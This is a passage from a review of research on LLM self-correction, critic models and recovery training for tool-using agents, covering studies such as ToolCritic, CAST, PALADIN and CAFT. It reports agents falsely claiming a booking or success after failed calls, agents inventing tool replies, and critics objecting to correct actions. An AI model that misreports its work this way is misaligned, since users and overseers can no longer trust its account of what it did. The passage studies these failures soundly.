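Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, traced much of the disagreement to researchers asking different questions: whether a model can improve its best answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result beats other methods. Researchers cannot use an oracle to answer any of these. For either of the first two, they must start from the best answer the system can produce, with a good prompt and whatever information the critic will have. For the third, they must compare self-correction with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation, such as a majority vote.

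The condition about shared information matters because, if a critic can consult the bus timetable and the agent can't, an improvement shows that the timetable is useful. The developer might do just as well to give it to the agent. CRITIC's maths tests meet the condition, because an interpreter has nothing to run until the model has written a program. Its main tests on factual questions don't, because the model wrote its first answer without searching. But Gou and colleagues also tested a version in which the model searched while answering and then used CRITIC to revise its answer. With ChatGPT, average F1 still rose from 61.6 to 68.0, though the critique added nothing on HotpotQA.

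Kamoi and colleagues also set conditions for negative results. Researchers who report that self-correction fails should use strong correction prompts and say so if they withheld tools that a real system would have. By these standards, the research up to May 2024 contained no convincing case of a model improving its answers to general tasks through its own prompted feedback, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If the task is to list politicians born in New York, for instance, the model can check each name separately. Reliable outside feedback did help, as did large-scale training in giving feedback.

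### Retests on newer models

Results from 2025 and 2026 no longer support a general claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains with and without outside sources, but more consistent gains with them. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues had five models or model families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini Pro, revise their own answers without tools. When the results were pooled across models, revision improved them on every benchmark.

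The largest and most consistent gains came on SAT, in which a model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. A solution can be hard to find, but it can be checked just by substituting the values. No model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems. By contrast, on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of the answers and spoiled 13.25%. Across BBEH's subtasks, revision tended to help more where answers were easier to verify. This pattern fits the exception that Kamoi and colleagues had allowed. It is also compatible with the evidence-based view, because a SAT problem contains everything needed to check its answer.

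*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. One of the biggest gains, Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, is suspect because the model usually scores far above 17.4% there, so its first attempt was probably not its best. Even so, revision changed 19% of the model's correct answers to wrong ones.

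Models trained to reason at length before answering gave mixed results. In Zhang's tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on GSM8K but changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right ones wrong, but about half of its initial reasoning hit a length limit, so this is a poor test of its ability. Such models may already correct some errors before they give a first answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without this training could recover from errors planted in their reasoning within a single response. Stav and colleagues suggest that this kind of correction is one reason Gemini Pro gained less from a second pass than weaker models did.

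A model's ability to judge its own work can also change during the loop. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models reason in separate steps, then check their answers and go back to the step they thought was wrong. The models judged their answers correctly 70% to 87% of the time and fixed more answers than they broke. But with each round they became worse at recognising the correct answers still in the loop. None of these retests covers the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

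### Counterexamples as critique

Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) provide the clearest recent comparison of kinds of feedback in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*. They asked Gemini 3 Flash Preview to write regular expressions for 30 described text patterns, such as seven or more letters in a row. A regular expression is a compact formula that accepts the strings fitting a pattern and rejects the rest. Their system, A-CEGIS, tests each attempt on 24 strings, half of which the expression should accept. If the attempt fails, the model receives up to two strings that the expression wrongly rejected and up to two that it wrongly accepted. These examples show whether the expression is too narrow or too broad and give the model specific cases to work from.

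| Feedback, with up to four attempts | Tasks solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| None (one attempt only) | 5 |
| A general request to correct the answer | 8 |
| The number of failed tests | 7 |
| Counterexamples | 27 |

The number of failed tests is also outside evidence from the same reliable check, yet it helped no more than a general request. The source of the feedback therefore matters less than whether it points towards a repair. Extra attempts can't explain the difference, because the counterexample version averaged 2.53 attempts per task, fewer than the other two loops.

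Still, 27 out of 30 overstates what a deployed agent would achieve. The test strings came from an oracle, a hidden correct expression, and the agent received counterexamples from the same 24 strings used to score it. With up to seven attempts, it passed all 24 on every task. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy then searched for more strings on which the agent's expression and the hidden one disagreed, and allowed up to two more repairs, but seven of the 30 expressions still failed.

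In some cases, the agent may also have learned things from the counterexamples that were missing from the description. One description was of strings that contain "dog", a character or a numeral. On its second attempt, the agent passed all 24 tests with an expression that accepted any string with "dog" in it, which seems a fair reading. After further counterexamples, its expression accepted "dog" only on its own. The agent had learned which reading of the description matched the hidden expression, and nobody could have worked that out from the words alone. A programmer with a good set of tests can give an agent much the same help, but somebody has to write those tests first.

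### When no reliable check exists

Outside evidence helps less in the bus booking. FindBus can confirm that buses run on the 15th, and a web search can confirm the fare, but only the user knows when they want to travel. The user's reply would be excellent outside evidence, but the critic must first notice that the agent hasn't asked for the travel date.

CRITIC has a similar limitation even when good sources exist. The model writes its own search queries, so it may never look up a false detail that it has no reason to doubt. The source may also be wrong. For example, a bus search may mix up the day and the month.

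Some decisions have no single right answer to check. Stav and colleagues included Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Many clues could work, and Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, which lowered its average score from 0.99 to 0.89. An assistant faces similar choices when it decides how much to ask a customer before acting, and no search engine or test suite can settle them. To object to the premature bus search, a critic has to know that the date should come from the user, which it can learn only from its instructions or training.

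## The case for critics trained on types of tool error

A critic can learn from examples that the date of a bus trip should come from the user. Some researchers therefore train a small model to recognise a defined set of errors and explain them to a larger agent. The small model doesn't have to be better at the agent's job, because noticing that nobody has given a date takes less ability than handling the whole booking. Tyen and colleagues also found that a model can often repair an error once it knows where the error is, so a small critic might be able to correct an agent many times its size.

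### Training on planted errors

A critic trained on types of tool error needs thousands of labelled errors. The easiest way to get them is to plant them, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert bugs into ChatGPT's code and explain them, then trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family critic, on human ratings of its critiques. CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. It was designed to help people judge code, not to correct an agent.

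For ToolCritic, Hamad and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to add errors to dialogues from the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, in which an assistant correctly uses tools to search and book. They wrote five to seven examples by hand for each of their eight error types. They then gave Claude these examples and a correct dialogue, and asked it to introduce an error into one turn and explain how a reader could spot it. To create a premature invocation, for instance, Claude could move a bus search to before the user had given the date. The dialogue ended at the altered turn. In early trials, Claude tended to choose early turns and the tools that appeared in the examples, so the researchers added a hint about where to put each error.

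This produced 2,400 dialogues, 300 for each error type, and they added 2,400 clean ones. To check quality, they read ten dialogues of each type and regenerated the batch if more than one didn't fit the definition. They conclude that at most 10% of the labels are wrong, but ten dialogues are too few to establish that, since a batch with 20% wrong labels would pass this check more than a third of the time.

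They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,600 of the dialogues. The model learned to name the error type and explain the error, or to report that the turn was sound. In testing, it judged every turn of each dialogue, so most of the turns it judged were correct, as they would be in real use. It caught about 90% of the planted errors (its recall), and about 80% of its objections were right (its precision).

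With only 22 training examples per type, the critic did well on three types of error, including false claims to have made a booking, but struggled with premature calls and wrong arguments. Hamad and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to spot quirks in how Claude wrote the errors, which real mistakes would not have.

### What 80% precision means

For every 100 planted errors, ToolCritic raised about 90 correct objections and 22 or 23 false alarms. How often a user would see a false alarm depends on how many correct turns the critic reviews. Figures in *Talking with Machines* (2023), a survey of dialogue systems, imply that dialogues in the dataset average about 20 messages, or ten exchanges between user and assistant. If the planted errors fell around the middle of their dialogues, the test contained roughly 15 correct turns for each error. The critic would then have objected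 to about 1.5% of correct turns, enough to interrupt about one in seven ten-turn dialogues that contain no errors.

Precision also depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. If $p$ is the share of turns that contain an error, $R$ the critic's recall and $f$ the share of sound turns it objects to, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{pR}{pR+(1-p)f}.$$

If $R$ and $f$ stay fixed, the critic's precision falls as the agent improves. With $R=0.9$ and $f=0.015$, precision is about 94% for an agent that errs in one turn out of five, but about 38% for an agent that errs in one turn out of a hundred. Most of the critic's objections to the second agent would be mistaken.

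The most common false alarm was "non-invocation hesitation", the label for an assistant that already has what it needs to call a tool but doesn't. An assistant that acts on this false alarm may call a tool too soon, which is an error ToolCritic is meant to prevent.

### Results on real errors

Hamad and colleagues next tested three assistants on dialogues with no planted errors. They compared ToolCritic with three alternatives: no correction, self-correction in the style of Reflexion, and a version of ToolCritic that passed on only the general description of the error type. A dialogue counted as a success if the assistant made every necessary tool call correctly and no unnecessary calls to action tools. The table gives average success rates over two runs.

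| Assistant | No correction | Self-correction | Error type only | Type and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.15% | 16.62% | 19.95% | 27.88% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.35% | 6.26% | 8.16% | 10.61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.46% | 3.90% | 3.90% | 10.15% |

ToolCritic nearly doubled Claude's success rate. The error type alone accounted for 5.8 points of the gain, and the explanation added 7.9. Hamad and colleagues suggest that an assistant may need only the label "premature invocation" to know what to do, whereas one told only that an argument is wrong still has to work out which one. With full feedback, 46% of Claude's calls to action tools were still wrong by the test's standard, down from 56%.

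The gain for Mistral was only 3.3 points, though it was consistent across the two runs. The Llama results can't show that the critic helped, because the two runs differed too much. In all four conditions, the standard deviation equals the mean, which most likely means that one run scored zero and the other scored twice the average.

The comparison may also favour ToolCritic because it was trained on thousands of dialogues that follow the dataset's conventions, while the assistants received no comparable training. In one dialogue, the user says, "That will work, please reserve", and the assistant asks for confirmation before buying the ticket. An assistant that bought the ticket at once would probably be marked wrong, although many users would be satisfied. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, a fair test would give the assistant some of the training dialogues as examples, or fine-tune it on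 them.

Hamad and colleagues start each turn from the correct conversation history, a method they took from *ToolTalk*, so their results also leave out the later effects of the critic's successes and mistakes. If ToolCritic stops an invented date from entering the record, the results do not count the later errors this prevents. When a false alarm leads the assistant to ask a confusing question, the history for the next turn omits that question.

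### The human check

Hamad and colleagues also inspected Claude's revisions in 100 dialogues. With full feedback, 26.67% of the cases they judged went from wrong to correct, compared with 13.51% with self-correction. Another 26.67% of the full-feedback cases went from correct to better, and 6.67% went from correct to wrong. The revision made no difference in 28.89%, and the critic missed an error in 11.11%.

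These percentages seem to come from only a few dozen turns, so they are less precise than they look. All of those for full feedback match whole-number counts out of 45, and those for self-correction match counts out of 37. If those counts are right, ToolCritic prompted 40 revisions, of which 12 fixed an error and three introduced one. The assistant's original reply was already correct in at least 15 of the 40, so at most 25 objections (63%) were justified, compared with 80% on planted errors. Most of the unjustified objections did no harm, and 12 led to a better reply, but the lower percentage suggests that planted errors are easier to judge than real ones.

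ToolCritic also has practical limits. It adds one model call per turn, plus another from the assistant whenever it flags an error, and training it requires a supply of correct dialogues. Its training data covers only 40 tools and has at most one call per turn. Hamad and colleagues show it detecting two errors with an alarm tool absent from that data but don't claim it can do so reliably. A company that added a new booking service might therefore have to retrain its critic.

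### A test in live conversations

A later experiment used real errors and let conversations continue to the end. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to look for three kinds of fault: unsupported information, violations of the company's rules, and wrong use of tools. They collected 2,500 customer-service runs by Qwen3-32B in a simulated shop and used a group of larger models to label and explain each action. The larger models had access to the correct sequence of actions, but the critics had only the information available to the agent at that step. In use, a critic reviews each action before it takes effect.

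Saeidi and colleagues then paired the critics with Qwen3-32B in four settings: the shop, an airline, a telephone company and a telehealth service. They measured how often the agent completed a task in a single run and how often it completed the same task in all four runs.

| Critic | Success in one run | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.8% | 6.0% |
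| Trained, 4B | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| Trained, 8B | 30.4% | 19.5% |

The trained critics made the agent's results more consistent but didn't raise its average success, so its failures fell more heavily on the same tasks. Consistency helps a company that needs to know which requests it can hand over to the agent, but it is a different benefit from the one reported for ToolCritic. The telephone and telehealth settings together also make up half of each average but have only 18 and 20 tasks, so a few tasks could account for much of the change.

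The stronger evidence comes from comparing the trained critics with GPT-4.1, a much larger model given the same job but no special training. False alarms made up 46.8% of all GPT-4.1's judgements, compared with 13.6% and 11.4% for the trained critics. GPT-4.1 objected to about two thirds of the correct actions, while the trained critics objected to 15% to 18%. Ta and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o also objected too often. Training on defined errors can thus teach a critic not to object to correct actions, which prompting a larger model often fails to do.

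Even so, the trained critics were wrong fairly often. Given these proportions, at most 64% of the 4B critic's objections and 68% of the 8B critic's could have been right, even if they had caught every faulty action. These limits are close to the 63% upper limit from ToolCritic's human check, and all three figures are well below its 80% on planted errors.

### Steering a coding agent

*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie et al., 2026) trained small critics for coding agents. These agents fix bugs in a software project by reading files, running commands and editing code for up to 150 steps. They often fail by drifting. They commit to an early guess, repeat a command that doesn't work, or keep going after they have fixed the bug. The critic therefore reviews the whole run every five or ten steps, along with its own earlier advice.

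The critic checks for 12 categories of error adapted from an earlier system, SWE-PRM. These include repeating steps, misidentifying the problem and failing to check the work. For each error it finds, the critic gives one sentence of evidence and one on how to recover. It then judges whether the agent is on track and adds a sentence or two of overall guidance. After step 100, it is also told how many steps the agent has used and instructed to recommend submitting any useful changes.

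To create training examples, Gandhi and colleagues ran two coding agents on 500 practice tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a critique every five steps. They kept critiques whether or not the agent solved the task, reasoning that success depends more on the agent than on the critic. They then trained two small, much weaker models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to reproduce the critiques.

The small critic was better at naming errors than at giving advice. Its error labels agreed fairly well with those of Opus (an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). But when another model judged 132 critiques, it rated 67% of the guidance from Opus as both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small critic's. Another 53% of the small critic's guidance was broadly correct but too vague, and 18% was wrong.

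A second stage of training therefore targeted the guidance. At each review point, the 4B critic wrote ten critiques, and Opus picked the best and the worst. Gandhi and colleagues kept a pair only if the best was both correct and clear and the worst was not. They trained the critic with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which maximises the average of

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_c\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_c\mid z)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(f_r\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_r\mid z)}\right).$$

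Here $z$ is the record under review, $f_c$ is the chosen critique and $f_r$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability that the critic in training writes a given critique, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives that probability before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the comparison. The expression increases as training raises the probability of the chosen critique relative to that of the rejected one.

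The table shows the share of 500 real software issues that each agent resolved on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The agents themselves received no training.

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained 4B | Trained 4B (both stages) | Trained 8B (first stage only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
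| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

Every agent improved by between 5.6 and 16 points with the better of the two trained critics, and none of these gains is plausibly due to chance. The results for GPT-OSS-120B are the most persuasive, because an untrained 4B critic made that agent worse, while a trained one of the same size raised its score by 14.4 points. The critic can also save money by shortening runs. The 8B critic reduced Qwen3-Next-80B's average cost per task from 8 cents to 3, including the cost of the critic.

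Part of the improvement came from getting agents to submit their work. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted in 36% of runs alone and 83% with the 8B critic. The untrained critic, which gave the same reminders about the step limit, raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score by 8.2 points. But more frequent submission can't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-OSS-120B submitted in 95% of runs without help, and Qwen3-32B solved more issues with the trained critics while submitting less often.

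The gains may not carry over fully to other projects, because the practice tasks came from the same software projects as the test, though from different issues. On 300 issues in programming languages absent from the critic's training, the 8B critic raised the scores of two agents by 2 points each, or six issues, from 9.7% to 11.7% and from 1.3% to 3.3%. The paper's introduction gives 2.6 to 3.6 points, which doesn't match its results. Without the critic, none of the six agents resolved more than 22% of the main test, so the results don't show that such a small critic could help a leading coding agent.

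### Why the critic withholds concrete actions

Gandhi and colleagues told Opus not to suggest code, commands or places to look, and to assume that the agent was competent unless there was clear evidence of a problem. They reasoned that a 4B critic is worse at programming than the agent it advises, so detailed instructions from it, which they call "backseat driving", would replace the agent's judgement with something weaker.

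Their experiments support only part of this reasoning. When Opus itself acted as the critic, detailed advice worked much better than general advice. Qwen3-32B scored 40.6% with detailed advice and 26.8% with general advice. But the agent was often copying. In a sample of 50 tasks with detailed advice, more than 30% of the lines in the final code were copied from the critic in 23 tasks, compared with one task under general advice. Opus was solving the problems, which is useful but defeats the purpose of a cheap critic. Copying also has risks. In one task, Opus mentioned two approaches without choosing between them, and the agent took the wrong one and wrote 46 lines of code around it.

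The choice between general and detailed advice mattered much less for the small critics. An 8B critic trained on general advice brought the two Qwen agents to 13.8% and 25.2%, while one trained on detailed advice brought them to 12.6% and 24.6%. These differences are only six and three issues out of 500, which could easily be chance. The results show that a small critic gains little from learning to prescribe code, but they don't show that this training harms the agent.

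The trained critic sometimes gave specific advice. In one successful case, an agent kept using an editing command that inserted duplicate copies of a method into a file. The critic identified both the repetition and the unsuitable tool and told the agent to rewrite the file another way. The agent submitted a correct fix ten steps later. In another, the critic named a file and line number. On one issue, however, it intervened 13 times, repeatedly telling an agent that was rereading the same code to look at the same method, and the agent stopped acting on its advice.

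## The case for training the agent itself to recover

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *ICRL* that a critique can often lead a model to the right behaviour, but the same model may fail at the same task once the critique is gone. Some researchers therefore train the agent on failures and their repairs, so that it can recover without a critic.

### PALADIN's objection to critics

Vuddanti and colleagues accept that critics make agents more reliable, but they object that "these feedback loops happen reactively and are sometimes of poor quality", especially when the critic lacks a varied set of tool errors to draw on. They add that critics tend to repair one call at a time, while recovering from a failure may require several decisions in a row.

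Suppose a bus company's server times out during a booking. Retrying the call will work if the server has come back. If it hasn't, the agent must decide how long to wait, whether to try another tool, and when to give up and tell the user they have no ticket. An agent that has learned only to fix the latest call may keep retrying or, worse, report a booking that never happened.

The complaint about error types applies mainly to critics that rely on a general prompt. It applies less to ToolCritic, which learned eight error types, and to the coding critics of Gandhi and colleagues, which learned twelve.

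### How PALADIN trains an agent

Vuddanti and colleagues took tasks from ToolBench, a collection built on thousands of real web services, and planted failures such as timeouts and garbled responses. They cut each task record off at the first failed call. GPT-5 received the task, the tool descriptions, the error and a dictionary of repairs, and wrote a continuation in which the agent recovers or stops gracefully. In one version of a task, a call times out, and the agent waits, checks its arguments and tries again. In another, the tool returns garbled data, and the agent may repeat part of the query or switch tools.

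The dictionary came from developer forums, software documentation, engineering blogs and earlier research. Under its guidance, an agent with an invalid access key should stop and report the problem, because retrying won't help. After an unexpected server error, the agent should retry at increasing intervals and give up after three or four failed attempts.

The finished training set has more than 50,000 trajectories. About 80% contain failures and recoveries, and the rest are clean, so that the agent also practises ordinary tool use. Each corrective step begins with the tag "Recovery:", which the training loss uses:

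$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PALADIN}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}.$$

Both terms penalise the model for assigning a low probability to the text it should have written. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ covers successful trajectories, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ covers only the text after the recovery tags, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight that text receives. The training adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, to preserve the model's existing abilities.

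The trained agent also gets help while it works. PALADIN keeps a bank $E$ of some 55 example failures $f_i$, each with a repair $r_i$. When the agent meets a failure $f_{\text{obs}}$, the system finds the most similar example,

$$f_{\text{ref}}=\arg\min_{f_i\in E} d(f_{\text{obs}},f_i),$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two error signatures. The agent then carries out the repair stored with that example.

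### Recovery rates

Vuddanti and colleagues built a test called PaladinEval, in which a simulator inserts one failure into a task and the agent then continues. The table gives failure recovery rates for four open-weight models.

| Model | Untrained | PALADIN without retrieval | Critic baseline | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.75% | 61.4% | 76.34% | 89.68% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.68% | 73.3% | 81.74% | 94.67% |
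| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.87% | 81.2% | 89.91% | 96.08% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.83% | 48.6% | 63.44% | 79.77% |

PALADIN also made agents less likely to report success when they had failed. Untrained Gemma falsely reported success after 71% of failures, compared with 27% for the critic baseline and 17% for PALADIN. The difference in task completion was smaller: PALADIN completed 78.4% of tasks and the critic baseline completed 72.8%.

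Recovery takes extra steps. Judging by the efficiency scores, untrained Gemma used about 2.1 steps per task and PALADIN about 3.2, but some of the untrained agent's apparent efficiency probably came from stopping too soon.

### A reconstructed critic

The critic in this comparison is a reconstruction, which the ICLR 2026 paper describes in two ways. In the main text, it has access to recovery procedures with probability 0.7, to imitate a critic that can retrieve only some of the outside information it needs. In the appendix, Gemma 12B reviews every tool call, and whenever it flags an error, the agent is directed to an oracle list of repairs for that error type. The model picks the most suitable repair and may try up to three times. Vuddanti and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from earlier CRITIC systems, where the model uses tools to devise its own corrections.

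If the main text is right, the choice of 0.7 may have largely determined the baseline's score. Suppose the agent always recovered when it had the repairs and otherwise did no better than the untrained model. Gemma's recovery rate would then be

$$0.7+0.3\times 0.2375\approx 77\%,$$

and Qwen's would be 81%, both very close to the measured rates. The match may be a coincidence, since the same calculation gives 85% for AM-Thinking, which reached 90%, and 77% for Llama, which reached only 63%. But with access 90% of the time, the calculation would put Gemma at 92%, above PALADIN.

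In the appendix's version, both systems use a list of repairs sorted by error type, so the experiment doesn't compare training alone with criticism alone. Gemma recovered from 24% of failures with neither training nor the list, 61% with training, 76% with a critic and the list, and 90% with training and the list. Training clearly helps, but the list accounts for much of PALADIN's advantage. Without it, all four trained models fall below the critic baseline.

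The size of that drop is somewhat uncertain. Vuddanti and colleagues compare the results without retrieval with their main results, but according to an appendix caption, the ablation used unseen error types. If so, harder failures may explain part of the drop. It would also help to know how an untrained agent performs with the same retrieval system, which the critic baseline only approximates.

PALADIN's retrieval, like the critics', begins only after an error. Vuddanti and colleagues call their method proactive because the agent has learned sequences of recovery steps in advance. This differs from repairing a single call, but it doesn't help the agent detect a failure any earlier.

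Another difficulty is that GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used in training, simulated the tools, and graded the results under guidelines that specified the expected recovery strategies. PALADIN's agents may therefore have learned to produce recoveries that GPT-5 would score highly, whether or not they would work with a real service. Vuddanti and colleagues ran the grader with fixed settings to make its scores repeatable, but the scores could still be biased.

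The reporting is also inconsistent. The results are for Gemma 12B, but the training details and the project's web page list Gemma 27B. The page's summary gives PALADIN an efficiency score of 0.94, which would mean barely more than one step per task, while the paper's scores imply about three. The evidence supports a large benefit from training plus retrieval, but I would not put much weight on the exact 13-point lead over a critic.

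### Learning from the agent's own failed calls

Planted failures may differ from the mistakes an agent makes by itself. *ToolReflection* (Polyakov, Alimova and colleagues, 2025) therefore collected the incorrect calls that models made on practice tasks. Each training example contains the incorrect call, the tool's response, and the correct call from the dataset. When a practice tool couldn't run, a dummy function checked the arguments and returned an error. The models, two versions of Vicuna and LLaMA 7B, date from 2023.

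Some of these errors would be hard to avoid even after reading the tool's documentation carefully. One unit converter accepts "Pa" but rejects "Pascals", which the agent learns only from the error message. In another task, the user wants a Chuck Norris joke about music. The dataset marks the documented call for a joke by category as the correct answer, but that call returns "Not Found". After training, the agent responded to this error by switching to a search function, which found a joke.

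The clearest evidence comes from 89 queries for five real tools that were absent from the training data. The agent had no examples of how to call these tools and could make up to three attempts.

| Training data | Correct on first attempt | Correct on last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool examples | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Plus examples of 141 invented tools | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Plus error corrections | 44.9% | 62.9% |

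Before the agent was trained on error corrections, further attempts didn't help it. Afterward, it could use the tool's response to fix about a third of its failures. Polyakov and colleagues report a total improvement of 56.2 points, but 33.7 of those came from the invented tools. In an easier version with examples of each call, the invented tools alone raised success from 47.5% to 72.9%, and error corrections added nothing.

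On ToolAlpaca, a benchmark with both simulated and real tools, the method raised accuracy on the real tools from 35.1% to 45.6%. On Multistep-100, where one call depends on the result of another, success rose only from 13% to 17%. In 45% of the tasks, the agent failed without receiving any error message. In another 28%, it received one and recognised the error but didn't fix it. Sometimes it gave up, but more often it wrote a new call and then made up the tool's reply, which left the surrounding software unable to extract the call.

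The type of error also affected recovery. On the 89 queries without call examples, the trained agent corrected 93% of malformed calls, 57% of faults in argument names or types, and 46% of wrong values. A wrong value often produces a response that doesn't reveal the problem. When asked for the coordinates of Rue de l'Église in Paris, for example, one agent left out the city and got the coordinates of a street with the same name in Boësses. The share of final calls that returned an error message fell from 51% to 25%, but the share that were wrong without returning an error rose from 9% to 12%.

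Vuddanti and colleagues included an adaptation of ToolReflection in their comparison, and it recovered from 65.86% of Gemma's failures. It scored higher than PALADIN without retrieval on all four models, though by less than half a point on Qwen. This further suggests that the large training set alone doesn't explain PALADIN's lead.

### Diagnosis as a trained skill

ToolReflection teaches an agent to imitate correct repairs. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2026) instead use reinforcement learning to train diagnosis and repair together. In their method, "structured reflection", the agent responds to a failed call by writing a short explanation of the failure based on evidence from the previous step. It then makes a corrected call and gives its final answer. They argue that prompts that merely encourage a model to think more don't teach it to find errors, so it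 tends to repeat a failed call.

In the bus example, a useful diagnosis would be that the tool rejected "12 March" because it requires the date in numbers. The next call should change the format but keep the same date. A vague reflection such as "I should check the inputs more carefully" might lead the agent to repeat the same call.

The training combines two algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, which generate several attempts at the same task and make the better-scoring ones more likely. Su and colleagues designed the reward for tool calls and built Tool-Reflection-Bench to test the result. Each task contains an erroneous call, a reflection and a corrected call, with separate tasks for training and testing. A program checks whether the call has a valid structure, runs, uses the right arguments and gives a consistent result, so grading doesn't depend on a language model as it does in PALADIN. Because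 the tasks are built around a known error, they test whether an agent can repair a mistake more than whether it would notice a plausible but wrong result.

Su and colleagues found significant improvements in error recovery and in success over several turns, with fewer redundant calls, on this benchmark and version 3 of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The drop in redundant calls matters because an agent could otherwise raise its recovery rate by trying everything.

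Fixed training sets also become less relevant as an agent improves, because its mistakes change. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) addresses this by turning each failed run during training into a new training example. A separate model, trained to simulate error messages, adds diagnostic feedback, and the agent then makes several attempts to recover from that point.

On the multi-turn part of version 4 of the leaderboard, this raised Qwen3-8B's error recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. These gains are far smaller than PALADIN's, but they were measured on an established benchmark, while PALADIN was tested on the same kinds of planted failures it was trained on.

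### Training on critiques as well as corrected actions

The agent can also learn from a critic during training and then work without one. *Beyond Corrected Actions* introduces critique-augmented agentic fine-tuning, or CAFT. A student agent attempts each practice task 16 times, and an expert model reviews every turn. When an action is wrong, the expert writes a critique and provides the action the student should have taken.

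The training examples follow a simple rule. Let $s_t$ be the record before the student's action $a_t$, $c_t$ the critique and $\tilde a_t$ the corrected action. A fixed message $\rho$ tells the student that its last action was wrong and asks for an explanation and a correction. The input $q_t$ and target output $y_t$ are then

$$(q_t,y_t)=\begin{cases}(s_t,\ a_t) & \text{if } a_t \text{ is correct,}\\ (s_t\oplus a_t\oplus\rho,\ c_t\oplus\tilde a_t) & \text{if } a_t \text{ is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

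For the premature bus search, the student would see its own search for 15 March and the message $\rho$. It would learn to write that the user hadn't given a date, then ask "When are you leaving?" Correct actions stay in the training data at a tenth of the weight, so that the student keeps doing what it already does well. Once deployed, the agent receives no critiques and isn't asked to write any.

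The experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop, and the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Gemma 4 31B was the expert. Action distillation, the comparison method, trains the student on the corrected action with the mistake removed from the record. Two ablations keep the mistake in the record, but one trains only on the correction and the other only on the critique. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

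| Test and student | Untrained | Both (CAFT) | Critique only | Correction only | Action distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| τ²-bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| τ²-bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| τ²-bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 52.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 54.6 |
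| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 59.6 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 31.6 |

CAFT beat action distillation in all eight settings, by 8.4 points on average. Without Nemotron's 27-point gain on WebShop, the average falls to 5.6. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since τ²-bench had only 60 test tasks, though each student attempted every task 16 times.

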